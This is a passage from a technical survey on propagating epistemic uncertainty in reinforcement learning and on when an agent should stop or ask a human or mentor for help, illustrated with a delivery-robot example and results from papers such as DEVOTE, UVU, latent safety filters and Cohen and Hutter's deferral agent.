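Many Bayesian agents alternate between inferring a distribution over Q-values from their current targets and using that distribution to produce new targets. In Bootstrapped DQN, each network learns from its own target. *Epistemic value estimation* (Schmitt and colleagues, 2023) instead keeps a bell curve over the weights of one network and draws weights from it to produce the target. It isn't obvious that repeating these steps leads to a stable distribution, or that the result is independent of the starting point.

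Van der Vaart, Spaan and Yorke-Smith (2025), in *Epistemic Bellman Operators*, give conditions under which it does. For a fixed policy, their operator draws a complete set of Q-values, Q′, from the current distribution and turns it into a new set:

Q = R + AQ′ + ε

R is the list of rewards, and A is γ times the table of transition probabilities between state-action pairs. ε is a random error that represents local uncertainty. If ε is independent of Q′, each application brings any two starting distributions closer together by a factor of at least γ, measured by the Wasserstein distance. Repeated application therefore converges to a single distribution. If ε averages to zero, the mean of that distribution is the ordinary solution of the Bellman equation, and its covariance matrix satisfies

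Σ_Q = A Σ_Q Aᵀ + Σ_ε

This is like an uncertainty Bellman equation for a whole table of covariances. At the fork with two independent routes, it gives the correct variance of 2 instead of 4.

But the operator can converge to the wrong posterior variance. It draws a new ε each time, so it repeats the mistake of treating visits to the same state as independent. Suppose a machine runs forever and earns an unknown average reward per step. If that average has a posterior variance of 1 and γ = 0.9, the operator gives a variance of 5.3 for the machine's value instead of 100.

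The convergence theorem also covers an agent that changes its policy to suit each draw, but the average Q-value is then too high because the agent takes the maximum of several noisy estimates, which tends to pick out positive errors. In a small task, van der Vaart and colleagues found that this bias grew in proportion to the local noise. It disappeared when the agent used one draw to choose the action and a second, independent draw to estimate its value. They conjecture that this version also converges.

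Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson examined what such agents are uncertain about in *Bayesian Bellman Operators* (2021). Their agent holds the current estimate Q̂ fixed, treats the target r + γQ̂(s′, a′) as a noisy observation, and infers a distribution over the average target. This distribution is a posterior over Bellman operators, the rules that turn one set of Q-values into the next, rather than over the Q-values themselves.

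Suppose the robot estimates the door's value at 5, and has driven down the corridor thousands of times without trying the door. It can be almost certain that the average target for the corridor is 0.9 × 0.8 × 5 = 3.6. But the estimate of 5 could be very wrong, so the corridor's value is still uncertain. To measure that uncertainty, the robot would have to draw operators from the posterior and solve the Bellman equation for each. *Bayesian Bellman Operators* points out that every operator corresponds to a complete task, so this is much like sampling models and solving them.

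### Replacing an ensemble with one network

Sampling several operators or training several critics takes a lot of computation, so some researchers try to get the same spread of estimates from a single network. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Luu and colleagues, 2026; journal version 2024) shares one set of weights among all members of an ensemble. In each layer, every member adjusts the shared weights with two lists of numbers of its own. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, ten separate networks would need about 655,000 weights, while this design needs about 71,000. A single forward pass gives every member's estimate.

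The agent learns cautiously by using the lowest estimate for the next state as its target. This can help it avoid overestimates, but it makes disagreement between members a poor measure of later uncertainty. Suppose two members value the door at 4 and 6, and the robot always gets there from the corridor. If each learned from its own estimate, they would value the corridor at 3.6 and 5.4. If both learn from the lower estimate, they agree on 3.6. The uncertainty at the door then lowers the corridor's estimated value but doesn't show up as disagreement there.

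Zanger and colleagues' universal value-function uncertainties (UVU) propagates uncertainty without an ensemble or a separate local term. Like random network distillation, it compares a trained network u with a fixed random network g. But instead of learning to copy g directly, u learns by temporal-difference learning from an artificial reward:

r_g = g(s, a) − γ g(s′, a′)

By construction, g is exactly the value function for this reward. If the data cover everything the policy will do, u can recover g and the error vanishes. But if the policy leaves the data at some later step, nothing corrects u's estimate there, and bootstrapping carries the error back to earlier steps.

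Suppose the robot has data on driving from the corridor to the door, but none on going through. The random network g gives 2 for the corridor and 5 for going through the door, while the untrained u gives 1 for going through. With γ = 0.9, the artificial reward in the corridor is 2 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.5, so u learns −2.5 + 0.9 × 1 = −1.6. The error, which is the difference between g and u, is 3.6 in the corridor and 4 at the door. The squared error in the corridor is therefore γ² times the squared error at the door, as it would be for a propagated variance.

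Zanger and colleagues proved that, for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, half of UVU's expected squared error equals the variance across an ensemble of Q-networks with different random starting weights. A UVU network with M independent pairs of outputs estimates this variance as well as M + 1 separate networks do. The estimate's typical relative error is 141% with one pair and 25% with 32. In their task-rejection experiment, UVU performed about as well as an ensemble of 35 networks with much less computation.

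However, neither UVU nor the ensemble variance in this theory is the same as the posterior variance of the value. UVU never uses the task's real rewards, so its uncertainty at the untried door would be just as high if the parcel were worth nothing. The formula for the ensemble variance doesn't contain the rewards either. In the idealised theory, one try at the door also removes the error there, because the artificial reward agrees with g whether or not the door opens. The measured uncertainty would then be zero, even though the robot would have learned little about how often the door opens.

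## Can a learned uncertainty function be trusted in states it has never seen?

A network that estimates propagated uncertainty learns only from the states in its training data. In a new state its output is an extrapolation, and training does nothing to make that output high. DQN-UBE and QU-SAC both have this weakness, although QU-SAC also trains on imagined runs, which can go somewhat beyond the recorded states. An agent can use its uncertainty estimate to guard against a bad value estimate, but it has no similar check on the uncertainty estimate itself.

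### How a warning disappears at the edge of the data

Suppose the delivery robot has driven from the lift to the door thousands of times and parked there every time. It now plans to go through the door. As before, going through is worth 9 or 1 with equal probability, so the variance is 16. The route to the door is familiar, so the local terms at the lift and in the corridor are close to 0. With γ = 0.9, the correct variance is 0.81 × 16 = 12.96 in the corridor and 10.50 at the lift.

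The network has plenty of data on parking at the door, where the correct variance is 0, and none on going through. Suppose its last layer describes parking with the features (1, 0) and going through with (0.96, 0.28), and that both variance estimates start at 16. Training lowers the estimate for parking to 0 by changing the first weight from 16 to 0. The estimate for going through also falls, from 16 to 0.64, although the robot has never tried it.

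Later updates carry the error back to earlier states. The corridor's target is 0 + 0.81 × 0.64 = 0.52, where 0 is its local term, and the lift's target is then 0.81 × 0.52 = 0.42. The robot has ample data on both states, so the network fits these wrong targets accurately. If the robot asks for help when the standard deviation exceeds 2, it gets no warning at the lift, in the corridor or at the door. A one-step novelty alarm would have gone off at the door, because the count of tries there is zero.

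Janz and colleagues described the same effect in a common exploration method, which starts every Q-value above the highest value the task allows so that untried actions look attractive. They warn that this optimism can disappear quickly with a neural network, because estimates for different actions move together and can drop even for actions the agent has never taken.

### Recomputing novelty at the next state

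One remedy is to have the network learn less. The agent can calculate the local term ν for any state and action it is considering, including untried ones, so the network needs to learn only the remainder, F:

F(s, a) = γ² E[ ν(s′, a′) + F(s′, a′) ]

The agent's estimate is then ν(s, a) + F(s, a). If every quantity were exact, this would give the same answer as the usual recursion. The two versions differ only where the network extrapolates. For going through the door, the table assumes a correctly scaled local term of 16 and a learned remainder of 0.

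| State and action | Correct variance | Network learns everything | Fresh local term plus learned remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door, go through | 16 | 0.64 | 16 |
| Corridor, drive forward | 12.96 | 0.52 | 12.96 |
| Lift, drive forward | 10.50 | 0.42 | 10.50 |

The task-rejection experiment by Zanger and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Their agents had to reject four of six tasks before starting, then attempt one of the other two. They earned a reward of 1 for each correct door they opened. Two of the agents used random network distillation as the local score and trained a second network to add up future scores. One used only the second network's output, while the other added a fresh local score to that output, both in the training targets and when choosing tasks.

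| Agent | Average return, smallest grid | Average return, largest grid |
|---|---|---|
| Random rejection | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| Learned sum of novelty alone | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| Learned sum plus fresh novelty | 10.41 | 5.64 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 6.72 |
| Ensemble of 35 networks | 10.58 | 6.53 |

The learned sum alone did worse than rejecting tasks at random. Zanger and colleagues point out that ordinary training adds novelty only for transitions in the data and never evaluates it for untried actions. This could reverse the ranking, because a task that keeps the agent within the data collects a small score at every step, while a task that soon leaves the data collects very little. They credit the remedy to an earlier paper on exploration, *Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zanger, Böhmer and Spaan, 2023).

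A fresh local term covers only the first untried step. If going through the door led to an endless series of equally uncertain steps, the correct variance there would be 16/(1 − 0.81), or about 84. With a learned remainder of 0, the estimate would still be 16. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* deals with this by using whichever is larger, the network's estimate or

ν(s, a) / (1 − γ²)

This floor treats every later step as equally unfamiliar. In this example it gives 84, which is correct for the endless series but more than five times too high if the run ends just beyond the door. The multiplier also rises with the discount factor, from about 5 at γ = 0.9 to 50 at γ = 0.99.

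An agent with a model of its environment can also look further ahead and calculate fresh local terms along each planned path. In the same paper's test on a DeepSea grid with 40 rows, using random network distillation and a correct model, agents that searched ahead for uncertainty took about 10,500 steps on average to first reach the goal. Agents that calculated a fresh term for only one step, then relied on the learned estimate, took about 22,800. These averages leave out the few runs that never found the goal. The search also steered agents towards uncertain places, so the comparison doesn't isolate how accurate the estimates were.

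### Staying uncertain between clusters of data

A fresh local term is only as reliable as the novelty score it uses, which may also come from a neural network. In a September 2026 paper, Diaz-Bone and colleagues examined how such scores fail and used the results to design an exploration algorithm, DEVOTE.

They started with ensembles that use *random priors*. Each member's output is the sum of a trained network and its own fixed random function, g. Where there are data, the network learns to cancel g. Elsewhere, some of g remains, and the members disagree because each has a different g.

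The choice of random function matters a great deal. In one test, the training inputs formed three tight clusters on a line. Both an ordinary ensemble and one whose priors were standard random networks became confident in the gaps between clusters, even where their predictions were wrong. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that these random networks were almost straight lines over the range of the data. Two points determine a straight line, so cancelling the prior at the clusters also largely cancels it between them.

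They replaced these priors with sums of random cosine waves. A setting called the *length scale* controls how far apart two inputs must be for their values of g to be nearly unrelated. With a suitable length scale, the uncertainty stayed high in the gaps.

They then tested the methods on eight standard regression datasets, removing the middle third of the inputs along one dimension from the training data. The first column below gives the probability that a removed input with a badly wrong prediction received a higher uncertainty score than a familiar input, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second gives the correlation between predicted uncertainty and error.

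| Method | Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Random-network priors | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Cosine priors, length scale 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |
| Cosine priors, length scale 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 |

The cosine priors were best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but the ordinary ensemble was better at predicting the size of the errors. An agent that stops at anything unfamiliar needs only to detect unfamiliar inputs. An agent that weighs the expected loss from continuing against the loss from asking for help also needs to predict how large its errors will be, which none of these methods did well.

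### Keeping the prior out of the reward

Random priors cause a further problem in temporal-difference learning. If Q is the sum of a trained network f and a fixed prior g, then f has to learn from an altered reward:

r + γ g(s′, a′) − g(s, a)

Suppose the true reward in the corridor is 0, and one member's prior is 2 in the corridor and 5 for going through the door. With γ = 0.9, that member's network trains on a reward of 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. Another member, with priors of 5 and 1, trains on 0.9 × 1 − 5 = −4.1. A perfect network would cancel these numbers exactly, but a real one leaves errors, which bootstrapping spreads through the value estimates.

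UVU uses the same difference, with the opposite sign, as its artificial reward. This doesn't harm the value estimates, because UVU trains a separate network on that reward, without the task's rewards. But UVU's fixed function is an ordinary random network, so its errors may also shrink between clusters of data.

DEVOTE keeps the signals apart by training three networks, each with its own loss:

1. The *base network* learns the ordinary value from the task's rewards.
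2. The *corrector*, c, learns to output −g for the states and actions in the data. The residual g + c is then close to 0 in familiar places and can remain large elsewhere.
3. The *residual network* learns γ times the sum of the next residual and its own estimate for the next state and action.

In the third step, the agent computes the residual afresh at the next state, which makes this another version of the fresh target. The ordinary temporal-difference loss is at most three times the sum of the three separate losses, so it is small whenever they are. Minimising only the ordinary loss constrains only the sum of the networks' outputs, so an error in one network can cancel an opposite error in another.

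If all three networks learn their targets perfectly, each member's uncertainty signal is the expected discounted sum of its residuals along the run. The spread of these sums across members is the propagated uncertainty. Each member sums positive and negative residuals before the agent measures the spread, so independent errors can partly cancel. At the fork with two equally likely routes, residuals with a variance of 4 on each route would give a variance of 2, which is correct. But the residuals depend on the random priors, not on the task's rewards, so their spread is not a variance in units of reward.

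To test the separated losses, Diaz-Bone and colleagues used cartpole swing-up, a simulated task in which a cart moves along a rail to swing a pole upright. They froze a partly trained policy and trained only the value and uncertainty networks for two million steps. They chose six configurations, ranging from a balanced pole to a cart speeding along the rail with the pole hanging down, and set the pole's angular velocity to 20 different values in each. They estimated each state's true value by averaging 16 runs, and its familiarity to the policy from 30,000 visited states.

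The separated losses produced uncertainty estimates that were better than those from ordinary temporal-difference learning at detecting unfamiliar states and tracking the error in the value. This held at every length scale tested, from 0.5 to 10, averaged over three random seeds. Ordinary temporal-difference learning gave nearly the same uncertainty in familiar and unfamiliar states, which would make it useless for telling them apart. Both methods still predicted the value badly in some unfamiliar states, and the true value was not always within one predicted standard deviation. On a simulated running robot with more joints, the separated losses improved both measures only at length scales of 2.5 and above.

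This sensitivity to the length scale is a problem for an agent that needs a reliable warning. For its exploration tests, DEVOTE used the length scale that gave the best exploration in preliminary runs, which was 1 in a maze and 7.5 for the running robot. A designer can't tune the length scale this way for hazards that are still unknown.

### Reachable novelty is not a variance

The version of DEVOTE that explores best replaces each residual with its absolute value, so positive and negative residuals no longer cancel. The residual network then learns the total size of the residuals the agent expects to meet. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that this gave a stronger and more stable exploration signal. In reward-free tests, DEVOTE visited more of the maze and more of the running robot's possible velocities than any of four other methods, and it matched the best of them on DeepSea. It also had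 the highest return on two control tasks where an easy reward could trap an agent before it found the real goal.

The total of the absolute residuals is neither a variance nor a standard deviation, and it grows faster with plan length than the standard deviation does. Suppose a plan has nine steps with independent residuals, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and there is no discounting. The standard deviation of their sum is 3, but the average absolute residual is about 0.8, so the absolute residuals add up to about 7.2 on average. With 100 steps, the figures are 10 and about 80. An alarm with a fixed threshold would therefore be biased against long plans, as it is when an agent adds standard deviations.

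### When the network stops adapting

Even a well-designed uncertainty network may fail to keep up with new data. As the agent explores, the states it revisits become less novel, so the network's training targets keep changing. Neural networks trained on changing targets can gradually lose the ability to learn, which is called *loss of plasticity*. One symptom is a growing share of *dormant* neurons, which hardly respond to any input.

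Diaz-Bone and colleagues demonstrated this in a U-shaped maze without rewards. Their remedy, a *soft reset*, periodically moves the weights part of the way towards fresh random values. In one pair of runs, the agents with and without soft resets both explored the area around the start for the first 250,000 steps. By 500,000 steps, the agent with resets had moved into the other corridor, while the one without them had stalled even though much of the maze was still new. Across five seeds, stronger resets led to wider exploration and fewer dormant neurons. Dormancy doesn't explain everything, since a moderate reset could almost eliminate dormant neurons while the agent still explored too little.

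A robot that keeps learning on the job could have the same trouble. An uncertainty network that has stopped adapting might keep flagging a door the robot now knows well, or fail to pass a new warning back to earlier states. But soft resets carry their own risk, because the residual network's output may mean very little immediately after its weights are moved halfway to random values. Until the network has retrained, the robot should not rely solely on an alarm that depends on that output. DEVOTE doesn't reset the corrector, so the fresh local term remains usable during retraining.

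### Ensembles trained on shared targets

Disagreement between value networks is another common measure of uncertainty, and whether it reaches earlier states depends on the training targets. *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) argues that the independence of ensemble members matters. It compares *independent* targets, where each network learns from its own estimate for the next state, with *shared* targets, where all the networks learn from the same number.

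When all the networks in an ensemble learn from the same target, their disagreement does not reflect uncertainty about later states. This happens whether the shared target is the lower of two estimates, as in the earlier case, or the average. The networks' estimates match in the corridor even though they still differ at the door, so the ensemble detects the uncertainty only when the agent reaches the door.

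Zanger and colleagues (2023) reach the same conclusion for ensembles that predict return distributions. With shared targets, disagreement reflects error relative to the current target, not the true return, so the agent needs a separate step to propagate it. Disagreement under shared targets is therefore a natural local term in a recursion. With independent targets, disagreement already includes later steps, so QU-SAC's U-net counts them repeatedly.

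Independent targets help only if the networks disagree about the untried action. If they all extrapolate the same way, as ordinary ensembles did between the clusters, they will pass the same false confidence back to the lift.

### Checks before relying on the network

The first check is to remove a whole region from the training data, because states removed at random would still have close neighbours in it. For the delivery robot, the designer could delete every record of going through one well-known door, retrain the network and look at the estimates at the door and at the lift. Both should rise if the plan is to go through that door, but the estimate at the lift should stay low if the plan is to park in front of it. A network that passes this check at the door but fails it at the lift is measuring only how novel the current state is.

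The second check is to compare predicted uncertainty with actual errors in the value. The designer restarts a simulator many times from the same state, follows the policy and averages the returns. This average has sampling error too. At a door that opens on 80% of tries, single returns have a standard deviation of 4. An average of 16 runs therefore has a typical error of 1, which is too large to detect a value error of 0.5. With 2,000 runs, the typical error falls to about 0.09.

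Prasad made two mistakes while building the audit of return distributions described earlier, and both are possible here too. Copying the simulator also copied its random number generator, so every restarted run had the same future, and the first audit wrongly indicated that none of the predicted risk was real. Prasad fixed this by giving each copy a new random seed. The second audit used 200 runs per action and a small fixed threshold, and it counted as confirmed two-thirds of the predicted differences in risk, all of which were sampling noise. Prasad fixed this by measuring how much two halves of the runs for a single action differed by chance.

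A high correlation between uncertainty and error is not enough for an alarm with a fixed threshold. If every predicted standard deviation were ten times too small, the correlation would be the same, but the alarm might never sound. The designer should also check the ratio of error to predicted standard deviation in each state, as Zhou and colleagues did. Over many states, the squares of these ratios should average close to 1.

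The third check is to move gradually away from the data, as Diaz-Bone and colleagues did by varying the pole's velocity, and plot the estimate against distance. The estimate should rise and, with cosine priors, then level off. If it falls far from the data, or in the gap between two familiar regions, the network's estimate is too low there. For propagated uncertainty, the designer should also measure from the edge of the data back through familiar states. If the steps are predictable and the only uncertainty lies at the untried door, the standard deviation should be multiplied by γ with each step back. With γ = 0.9, ten steps before the door it should be about 35% of its value at the door. A much smaller figure means that bootstrapping is failing to carry the uncertainty back, and a much larger one suggests that the same uncertainty is being counted more than once.

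## When would each kind of trigger make an agent stop or ask for help?

A *reactive trigger* stops an agent when its current state is unfamiliar, while an *anticipatory trigger* stops it because of uncertainty it expects to meet later. Even if every uncertainty estimate is exact, the two triggers stop the agent at different times, and either can stop it at the wrong time.

### A one-way door

A delivery robot leaves the lift at step 0. At step 10 it goes through a door that locks behind it, so step 9 is its last chance to turn back. At step 12 it reaches ground it has never crossed, and the value from there has a variance of 400, or a standard deviation of 20. Everything before step 12 is familiar and predictable. The discount factor γ is 0.99, and the robot stops when its score exceeds 10. The novelty score here is the standard deviation that the current state contributes by itself, which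 puts both triggers on the same scale.

| Score | Step 0 | Step 8 | Step 9 | Step 10 | Step 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step novelty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Propagated uncertainty | 17.7 | 19.2 | 19.4 | 19.6 | 20 |

The novelty trigger goes off at step 12, when the robot can no longer retreat. The propagated trigger goes off at step 0, before the robot has moved. Stopping then is safe but nine steps earlier than necessary, so the robot loses whatever it could have done on the way.

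A threshold of 19.3 would delay the propagated alarm until step 9, but only by luck, because the score would rise by about 1% per step even if the door never locked. The variance measures the robot's uncertainty about its return, not whether it can turn back. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* treats *earliness*, meaning whether an estimate triggers while recovery is still possible, as a separate property from calibration. In this example, the novelty score could be perfectly calibrated and still fail to trigger while recovery is possible.

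### When the robot rarely reaches the unknown ground

Suppose a signal beyond the door sends the robot to familiar ground on nine runs in ten and to the unknown ground on one in ten. At step 9, an uncertainty Bellman equation without the gap term gives a variance of 0.1 × 0.99⁶ × 400 = 37.7, or a standard deviation of 6.1. The exact equation, which subtracts that term, gives a standard deviation of 1.9. Under either equation, the robot goes through the door without an alarm. On the one run in ten that leads to the unknown ground, both triggers go off at step 12.

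The alarm would go off at step 9 only if the robot reached the unknown ground on at least 27% of runs, or 52% if the gap term is included. The low figures are correct for the average return, but an owner with one robot may care more about losing it on the tenth run than about the average.

One remedy is to propagate the worst case by giving each state the largest uncertainty among the states that might follow it. The score at step 9 is then about 19 again, but it would still be that high if the chance of reaching the unknown ground were one in a million. A Dirichlet posterior gives every possible next state some probability, so in practice the robot would have to ignore transitions below a chosen probability.

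Another remedy is to propagate the probability of reaching unknown ground:

R(s) = 1 on unknown ground, and R(s) = E[ R(s′) ] elsewhere

Here R is 0.1 at every step up to the signal, with no discounting, so an overseer who tolerates a 5% chance would get the warning in time. R is easier to interpret than a standard deviation, but it doesn't depend on how much is at stake, so it would be the same for a muddy path and a cliff.

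Both remedies still raise the alarm at step 0. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use a recursion that takes retreat into account. Leaving out its discounting, it is

S(s) = min{ m(s), max over actions of S(s′) }

The margin m is positive in a safe, familiar situation and negative in a known failure or when the uncertainty of the robot's last transition exceeds a threshold. S is the lowest margin the robot will meet even if it does its best to avoid both.

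If the robot always reaches the unknown ground after the door, and the margins are 1 and −1, then S is −1 at steps 10 to 12 because no action avoids the unknown ground. At step 9, S is 1 because the robot can still turn back. The filter checks the state that the robot's planned action leads to, so it lets the robot walk to step 9 and then overrides the plan to go through the door.

This recursion takes the worst moment along a run, but it can miss a rare bad outcome if it averages over next states. With the signal that sends one run in ten to the unknown ground, averaging gives S = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 at step 11, and the filter doesn't intervene. Seo and colleagues sample the next state from a learned model, so training could average out a rare branch in this way. *When World Models Lie* (2026) instead computes the worst imagined future within a set of plausible prediction errors,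 and adjusts the size of that set while the robot operates.

Seo and colleagues also show why the filter should score transitions instead of predicted states. They trained a model of a simple car on data in which the car never entered one of two danger zones. When the model had to predict what would happen if the car drove into that zone, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. The predicted state looked familiar, although the transition was impossible.

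The uncertainty threshold is set using held-out familiar runs, so that familiar transitions stay below it with a chosen probability. This limits false alarms in familiar conditions, but it can't limit missed hazards because the calibration data contain no hazards.

### High variance is not the same as danger

The unknown ground could have a variance of 400 because it is equally likely to be worth 30 or −10, or because it is equally likely to be worth 50 or 10. Suppose that turning back and asking for help is worth 5. If the ground is worth 50 or 10, going on is better than asking under both models, so the robot has no reason to stop. Ground that is certainly worth −10 has a variance of 0 and sets off neither trigger, but the robot should avoid it.

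A better rule compares a lower bound on the value of continuing with the value of deferring:

stop if V̄(s) − k√U(s) < D(s) − c

V̄ is the mean value of continuing, D is the value of handing over in the current state, c is the cost of asking, and k sets the level of caution. Luis and colleagues use an expression like the left-hand side to train cautious policies, and the right-hand side turns it into a stopping rule. Ignoring discounting, and counting the cost of asking in the 5, the rule with k = 1 gives:

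| Possible values of the ground | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or 10 | 20 | 10 | Continue |
| 30 or −10 | 20 | −10 | Ask |
| Certainly −10 | 0 | −10 | Ask |

With k = 0, the robot would continue in the middle row because the mean is 10. So the designer still has to decide how much expected value to give up for caution. Subtracting standard deviations can also make the robot reject a plan that is at least as good as stopping under every model, as an earlier example showed.

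*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) avoids that problem by comparing the two options within each sampled model. Its agent defers if, in more than a fraction τ of the models, continuing is worth less than deferring minus a penalty for asking. With τ = 0.2, the robot would ask about ground worth 30 or −10, because continuing is worse in half the models, but not about ground worth 50 or 10, where continuing is never worse. Comparing within each model also accounts for any correlation between the values of continuing and deferring.

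The value of deferring to a human also depends on the state. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that an agent trying out new policies may reach states where even switching back to a trusted baseline policy doesn't easily restore good performance. At step 9 a human can still send the robot home, but by step 12 the robot is already locked in. An agent that asked for help wherever its uncertainty was highest would ask at step 12, when help is least useful.

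### The option to stop later

U describes the return of a policy that never stops. This is why the propagated trigger goes off at step 0: it treats the robot as committed to the whole route. A robot at step 8 can take one more step and still turn back, so its decision is between stopping now and keeping the option open:

J(s) = max{ D(s) − c, r(s) + γ E[ J(s′) ] }

J is the value of acting well when the robot may stop at any later step, and r is the reward for the next step. Suppose the robot earns 1 on each of its nine steps from step 0 to step 9, by dropping off small parcels. Asking for help is worth 5 up to step 9 and −15 beyond the door, after the cost of asking. To be cautious, the robot counts the unknown ground at its lower bound of −10. Working backwards:

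1. At steps 12, 11 and 10, going on is worth −10, −9.9 and −9.8. Each is better than −15, so the robot would keep going.
2. At step 9, going on is worth −9.7 and asking is worth 5, so the robot asks.
3. At step 8, going on is worth 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, so the robot waits.
4. At step 0, waiting until step 9 is worth 13.2.

A robot that stopped at step 0 would get only 5. If it earned and learned nothing while waiting, it might as well stop at once.

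Waiting for information can be worthwhile even if the agent collects no rewards in the meantime. Suppose a window at step 9 shows the robot whether the ground is worth 30 or −10. The robot can then go on if it is worth 30 and ask for help if it is worth −10, which is worth 17.1 on average at step 9. Without the window, going on is worth 9.7 on average. From step 0, the plan to look first has a standard deviation of 11, so a threshold of 10 would still stop the robot. But with the parcels included, the plan is worth at least 13.2 under either model, far more than stopping immediately.

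Waiting is safe only if the robot is right about where it can still turn back. At step 8, it should stop if there is more than about a 6.5% chance that it will no longer be able to turn back at step 9. The recursion accounts for this chance if the robot's model includes it, but a robot whose model leaves out the possibility of doors locking will wait too long.

Joshi and colleagues use a version of this recursion with a posterior over models. Their agent has a fixed policy and can hand over to an expert for one step at a time. It works backwards from the last step and compares deferring now with deferring one step later, counting any deferrals after that. The later deferral rule is the same in every sampled model, so the comparison doesn't assume the agent knows which model is true. On the robot's route, deferring early gains nothing because the expert would also walk on towards step 9. The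 agent defers at step 9, where the expert would turn round but the robot, following its own policy, would not.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Commit and When to Defer*, study the same trade-off in tasks where information improves as options expire. For choices that will remain available, they compare the most the agent could lose by waiting with its expected gain from choosing later, when it has better information. If the expected gain is at least as large as that loss, the agent can find a best decision by considering only the options that are about to expire, one of which is to move on to the next stage. At step 9, the robot has to decide whether to turn back, but it can wait to choose between two routes beyond the door. Liu and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean the agent should always use an option because it is about to expire.

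### Novelty that spreads upstream

Suppose the robot propagates a raw novelty score instead of uncertainty in units of value, and at step 12 it meets the newly painted orange wall instead of the unknown ground. The one-step trigger halts the robot once, in front of the wall. If the wall's score is 20, the propagated trigger halts it up to 68 steps earlier on every route that is certain to pass the wall, so an irrelevant change stops the robot across a large part of the building.

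The reply is to convert novelty into units of value before propagating it. Zhou's local term does this. It is 0 when all possible next states have the same mean value, so the wall adds nothing. But the term relies on value estimates, which may be wrong where the robot has no data. If the value network assigns a pit the same value as ordinary floor, the local term is 0 there too.

Seo and colleagues accept the opposite error by having their filter treat any sufficiently unfamiliar transition as a failure, whatever its estimated value. The filter would therefore keep the robot away from the orange wall. But its alarm extends back along the route only to the last place where the robot can avoid the wall, so the robot can still use the rest of the route.

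### A change of plan

A propagated uncertainty estimate is valid only for the policy used to compute it. In Luis and colleagues' exact equation for Q-values, the policy appears both in the local term and in the average over later steps. If the robot decides to turn back at step 9, its propagated uncertainty at step 0 drops from 17.7 to 0 without any new data, so the old estimate would cause a false alarm. Switching from turning back to going through the door is more dangerous, because the old estimate of 0 would not trigger a warning.

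Storing U for each state and action lets the estimate account for a different next action, but it still assumes the robot follows the old policy afterwards. If the plan changes, the robot has to recompute the estimate or train a network that takes the policy as an input.

A stopping rule is part of the policy, so adding one changes the uncertainty the rule uses. In a task with a fixed number of steps, the robot can avoid this circularity by working backwards from the last step, so that its later decisions are already settled when it evaluates an earlier one. A learning agent whose policy keeps changing has no settled later decisions to work back from.

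### Deferring when the mentor might do better

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent that can hand any decision to a mentor. It keeps one posterior over models of the world and another over models of the mentor. At each step it does the following:

1. It collects the most probable world models until together they have more than a fraction β of the posterior probability.
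2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models, and calls this value Y.
3. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random, and calculates X, the value of following that mentor in that world.
4. It defers if X is greater than Y plus a random positive number, or if Y is 0.

This is a lower-bound rule, and it is anticipatory because both values cover the whole future. But neither value includes the option to defer later, so the rule doesn't search for the last safe moment to ask.

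Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's own policy eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to 0. Their safety result concerns any event E that has never happened before. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / (c_E w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world model. The proof considers a second model that matches the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. c_E is the prior probability of this second model divided by w(μ). Until E happens, no data can distinguish the two models. If β is high enough, the second model stays in the worst-case set and makes any action that causes E look worthless.

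β may have to be very close to 1. If c_E w(μ) is 0.001, then β = 0.95 gives a bound of 50, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. For a bound of 1%, β must be 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a period in which the mentor acts, which could raise the probability of the true model before the agent takes over.

The results depend on several conditions:

- The true world and the mentor's policy must be among the models the agent considers.
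- Observed rewards must stay above some positive minimum.
- The set of world models must be rich enough to include ones that detect E.
- The performance results hold only in the limit, with no rate, and the calculations are intractable in general.

The mentor must also avoid the catastrophe. The theorem allows the robot to hand over at step 11, when the mentor has no safe move left. To protect the robot at the door, the theorem has to apply to going through the door, and that must be unprecedented too.

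*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the trigger. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward as low as −L. After a long run of high rewards, the agent has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. A mentor takes over for one step whenever the value of the agent's best plan is −1 or less, and also at random times, which become rarer over time.

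If the agent can receive only a steady reward of 1 or, after a disaster, a permanent reward of −L, this threshold requires the discounted probability of disaster to stay below 2/(L + 1). With L = 99, the limit is 2%. At step 9, the robot would turn back if that kept the probability below the limit. It would call the mentor only if even its best plan were too risky.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's shortfall against its best mentor grows more slowly than time, and that no sufficiently simple computable event happens for the first time through the agent's own policy. The proofs assume that the true environment is again among the agent's models, that the real rewards are never negative, and that the mentors are safe. The agent is a variant of AIXI, a theoretical ideal that no computer can run exactly.

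### When unfamiliarity is enough

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that an agent can avoid catastrophe with a reactive trigger. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it in every round.

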